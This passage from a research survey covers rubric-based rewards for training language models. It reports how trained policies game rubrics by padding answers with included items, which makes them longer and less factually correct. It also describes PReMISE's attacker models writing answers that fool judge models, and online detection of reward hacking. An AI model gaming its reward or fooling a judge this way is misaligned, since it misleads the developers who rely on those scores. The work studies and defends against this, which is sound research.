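Here L(y) is the answer's length in tokens. The gap Δ is negative at first and approaches zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted to. Its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each run, and Δ peaked within 100 steps of those scores. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy only with its own attempts to follow that rubric.

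### What the criteria left out

More accurate judging didn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, panel models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4 percent. They also rated both sets of answers on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training |
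|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The judges without a rubric were still instructed to rate five general qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions were in effect a general rubric that emphasises what the prompt-specific ones neglect, so part of the disagreement follows from the design. No people compared the answers. Even so, a drop in factual correctness is a serious fault in medical advice by almost any standard.

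The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Those that forbid something or require the judge to check whether a claim is true carried 8.6 percent. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, were more balanced, but criteria that reward inclusion still carried 76.1 percent of the weight. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than to anticipate all the ways an answer could go wrong.

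During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. After weighting, the first change raises the average reward by roughly 13 points out of 100, and the second lowers it by about 0.2. Even a policy that failed every criterion in the other group would have lost only about 4.4 points, a third of the gain from meeting more inclusion criteria.

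Answers also grew longer. With GPT-OSS-120B, average length increased 2.8 times in medicine and 1.6 times in science. With GPT-4o-mini, it increased 4.1 times in medicine and 2.4 times in science. The longer answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones. This doesn't by itself show that the policy became less accurate per claim, since an answer with twice as many claims would contain twice as many false ones at the same error rate.

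The researchers looked for a connection by following each prompt through training. Comparing different prompts would have been misleading, because difficult prompts tend to produce both lower rubric scores and more errors. When answers to a prompt met more inclusion criteria, they also tended to be longer and make more claims. The researchers found no such association for the other group of criteria.

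Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria, which would test whether the imbalance causes the decline, and they ran each configuration only once. The effect of the judge is clearer. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

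### Telling the best answers apart

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that ranking errors do the most damage in training when they occur among the best answers. The proof starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original policy. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the original probability of an answer with reward r by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When β is 0.1, the multiplier for an answer with a reward of 1 is about 148 times the multiplier for one with a reward of 0.5.

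Suppose the true quality of the untrained policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rubric may put the answers in the wrong order, but suppose its rewards are also spread evenly over that range. The average true quality after training is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where q(u) is the true quality of answers that receive reward u. The exponential makes the quality of the highest-scoring answers count most. The table applies the formula to a perfect rubric and two faulty ones. One faulty rubric reverses the order of the worse half of answers, and the other reverses the better half.

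| Penalty β | Perfect rubric | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (light training) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 (heavy training) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The untrained policy averages 0.5. Both faulty rubrics rank 75 percent of randomly drawn pairs correctly, since each fails only when both answers come from its reversed half. Yet under heavy training, one works as well as a perfect rubric and the other loses nearly all its benefit, a difference that accuracy on random pairs can't reveal.

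The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get equal rewards, so it doesn't cover a rubric that favours the longer of two equally good answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of fault.

To make each prompt's rubric better at telling the best answers apart, Zhang and colleagues refine it on answers from models much stronger than the policy. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt, and a judge uses it to score a pool of candidate answers. GPT-4.1 then identifies how the top two differ and adds or sharpens criteria to separate them. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats. No person says which of the two answers is better, so the refined criteria depend on GPT-4.1's preferences.

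The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base against these rubrics. They compared pairs of answers from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) with pairs from a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and tried a pool of 16 answers per prompt from several strong models. The first three columns of results give the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy to Qwen3-8B, the fully trained version of the same model.

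| Training | General | Health | Finance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers from the great model | 35.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 0.300 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 0.300 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 0.316 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 0.335 |
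| Refined on four great, varied pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 0.351 |

The policy trained on the unrefined rubric did worse on general and health prompts than one trained to imitate strong answers. Refining the rubric with one pair of great answers instead of one pair of good answers added three to four points in each field. Using more varied answers added 3.0 points in health but only 1.0 and 0.7 in the other two fields, and those smaller gains could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report that refinement on better and more varied answers also reduced over-optimisation in longer training runs.

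GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was deliberate, because it removes any mismatch between the preferences behind the rubrics and those behind the test, but it means the win rates measure how well the policy matches GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is better evidence of real improvement because physicians wrote those criteria, though the score still mostly rewards responses for including what the criteria list.

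### Testing criteria with answers written to cheat

Before training, a developer can look for loopholes by having another model try to exploit the criteria. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in its audit of general rubrics. An attacker model reads a criterion and writes an answer that should get a high score from the judge model while violating the criterion's purpose. For example, a judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers might give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days. A third model then decides whether the answer is an exploit, without being shown the score or the attacker's strategy. The fool rate is the share of attacks that earn a high score and are confirmed as exploits.

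The audit also measures whether criteria are well formed, whether different judges give consistent results, and how well the rubric predicts people's preferences. Roy and colleagues compared their own method with five other sources of criteria on four preference datasets: Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ, and AgentEval. CritiQ extracts criteria for judging data quality, and AgentEval writes criteria from a task description.

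No source did best on every measure. AgentEval produced the most agreement between judges, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.58 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate, 30 percent, and the highest accuracy on preference pairs, 68.7 percent. The audit found that high agreement doesn't guarantee a low fool rate, since the same trick can fool several judges.

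The researchers then tried two repairs on their own criteria. One was selection, in which they scored both answers in each pair and kept only the criteria that favoured the preferred answer in a large enough share of the pairs they applied to. Many of the discarded criteria, such as those about length, often gave the two answers different scores but favoured the wrong one about half the time. Selection raised average accuracy across three judges from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, which only matched Auto-Rubric.

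The other repair is refinement, in which a model rewrites criteria using examples of answers that fooled the judge. The model may state when a criterion applies, list what must not earn credit, or cap the score when an essential part is missing. The program accepts a new version only if it lowers the fool rate on separate examples without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount. Refinement lowered the fool rate from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while α fell only from 0.531 to 0.519.

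More than a third of attacks still succeeded, and Auto-Rubric's criteria had a lower fool rate without any refinement. Reinforcement learning may also find loopholes that this test misses, because a policy tries thousands of answers and repeats whatever earns a reward, while the attacker has to work out an exploit from the wording of a criterion.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Since nobody can foresee every exploit, a developer can watch what the policy produces and revise the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. Before each update, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the original policy or the policy from the previous step. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover,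 looks for signs of reward hacking, and turns its findings into new weighted criteria. Another language model call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, which the program adds to the rubric before calculating rewards.

A bound motivates the method. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. Let g_U be the average training update under the true reward and g_R the update under the rubric. Then

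$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2}\;\cdot\; \lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

where ‖w_I‖₁ is the total size of the missing weights. Adding missing criteria reduces this total and so tightens the bound. The result assumes that the existing criteria have the right weights, and it doesn't cover new criteria that are wrong or irrelevant.

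One of the paper's examples shows that risk. A prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a new criterion could reward saying that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward an error.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of prompts. The first three columns below come from the general set, and the last, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, comes from the expert set.

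| Training | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| + fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| + criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| + comparisons with the original policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
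| + comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Human-written rubrics raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points but didn't improve the length-adjusted rate, which fits the finding that rubrics encourage longer answers. Online revision raised the plain rate by up to 8.6 points more and the adjusted rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points. It also did better than adding criteria based on single answers, so the benefit of comparing answers doesn't seem to come only from having a longer rubric.

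### Separating the revision from further training

When a developer revises a rubric between rounds of training, any later improvement may come from the extra training rather than the revision. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *RubricOpt*, though they placed the rubric alongside the prompt instead of using it to produce a reward. They included it during much of DPO training, without changing the preference pairs or labels, and removed it for testing.

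The rubric has eight parts, each specifying what to prefer and what to avoid. After a round of training, the policy reviews feedback on its own test answers and decides whether the rubric already covers each recurring failure. If it does, the wording stays, because the policy hasn't learned the requirement yet. If it doesn't, the policy proposes a small edit, and a fixed set of automatic checks accepts or rejects it. In the main test, the only accepted edit added seven words to the part about factual support. It replaced "common knowledge" with "explicitly sourced common knowledge" and added a warning against vague inferences.

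Chen and colleagues then continued training Qwen3-4B from the same checkpoint with the old rubric and with the edited one, using the same data and random seed.

| Test | Before further training | Old rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning tasks (%) | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MT-Bench, chat quality (out of 10) | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
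| WildBench, chat quality (out of 10) | 3.73 | 3.78 | 3.84 |

BBH scores improved with the edited rubric, but they improved slightly more with the old one, so the edit can't be credited with the gain. The edit's clearest benefit was on MT-Bench, where it mostly prevented a decline. This benefit may not carry over to new tasks, because the feedback that led to the edit overlapped with the test questions. For a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the policy proposed no changes because it classified every failure as already covered by the rubric.

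### What repeated revision costs

The expert set used by Rezaei and colleagues has 1,864 prompts, and training went through them three times, with 16 answers per prompt each time. At one call per answer, grading takes 89,472 calls. Online revision adds 44,736 calls for comparisons and 5,592 to merge duplicates, an increase of 56 percent. Rubrics also grow from an average of 18 criteria to about 26, so the judge gives about 44 percent more verdicts. The version that uses the original policy as its control must also generate extra answers.

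Refining rubrics before training also takes many calls. If each of the four pairs in Zhang and colleagues' best version requires one round of scoring 16 answers, 5,000 prompts take 320,000 scorings. RubricOpt makes fewer changes, but each of its rounds involves five stages of analysis and, in the main test, another 566 training steps.

None of these methods searches again for the best subset of criteria as the policy changes. Online revision adds criteria without testing them against people's preferences, and RubricOpt edits the wording of existing ones. Suppose a developer repeated the earlier selection of 5 criteria from 60, using 70 pairs, every 25 steps of a 475-step run. The 19 selections would take 79,800 verdicts on pairs, fewer than the calls needed to grade the expert set. With fresh pairs each time, the gap between measured and true accuracy would be at most 39 points for all 19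 rubrics at 95 percent confidence, compared with 36 points for a single selection.

The preference labels would be harder to obtain. Old labels don't cover faults that the policy has recently developed, so people would have to compare 70 pairs of new answers for each selection, or 1,330 pairs in total. Training would have to pause until they finished each set. A language model could label the pairs faster, but it might miss the same faults as the judge.
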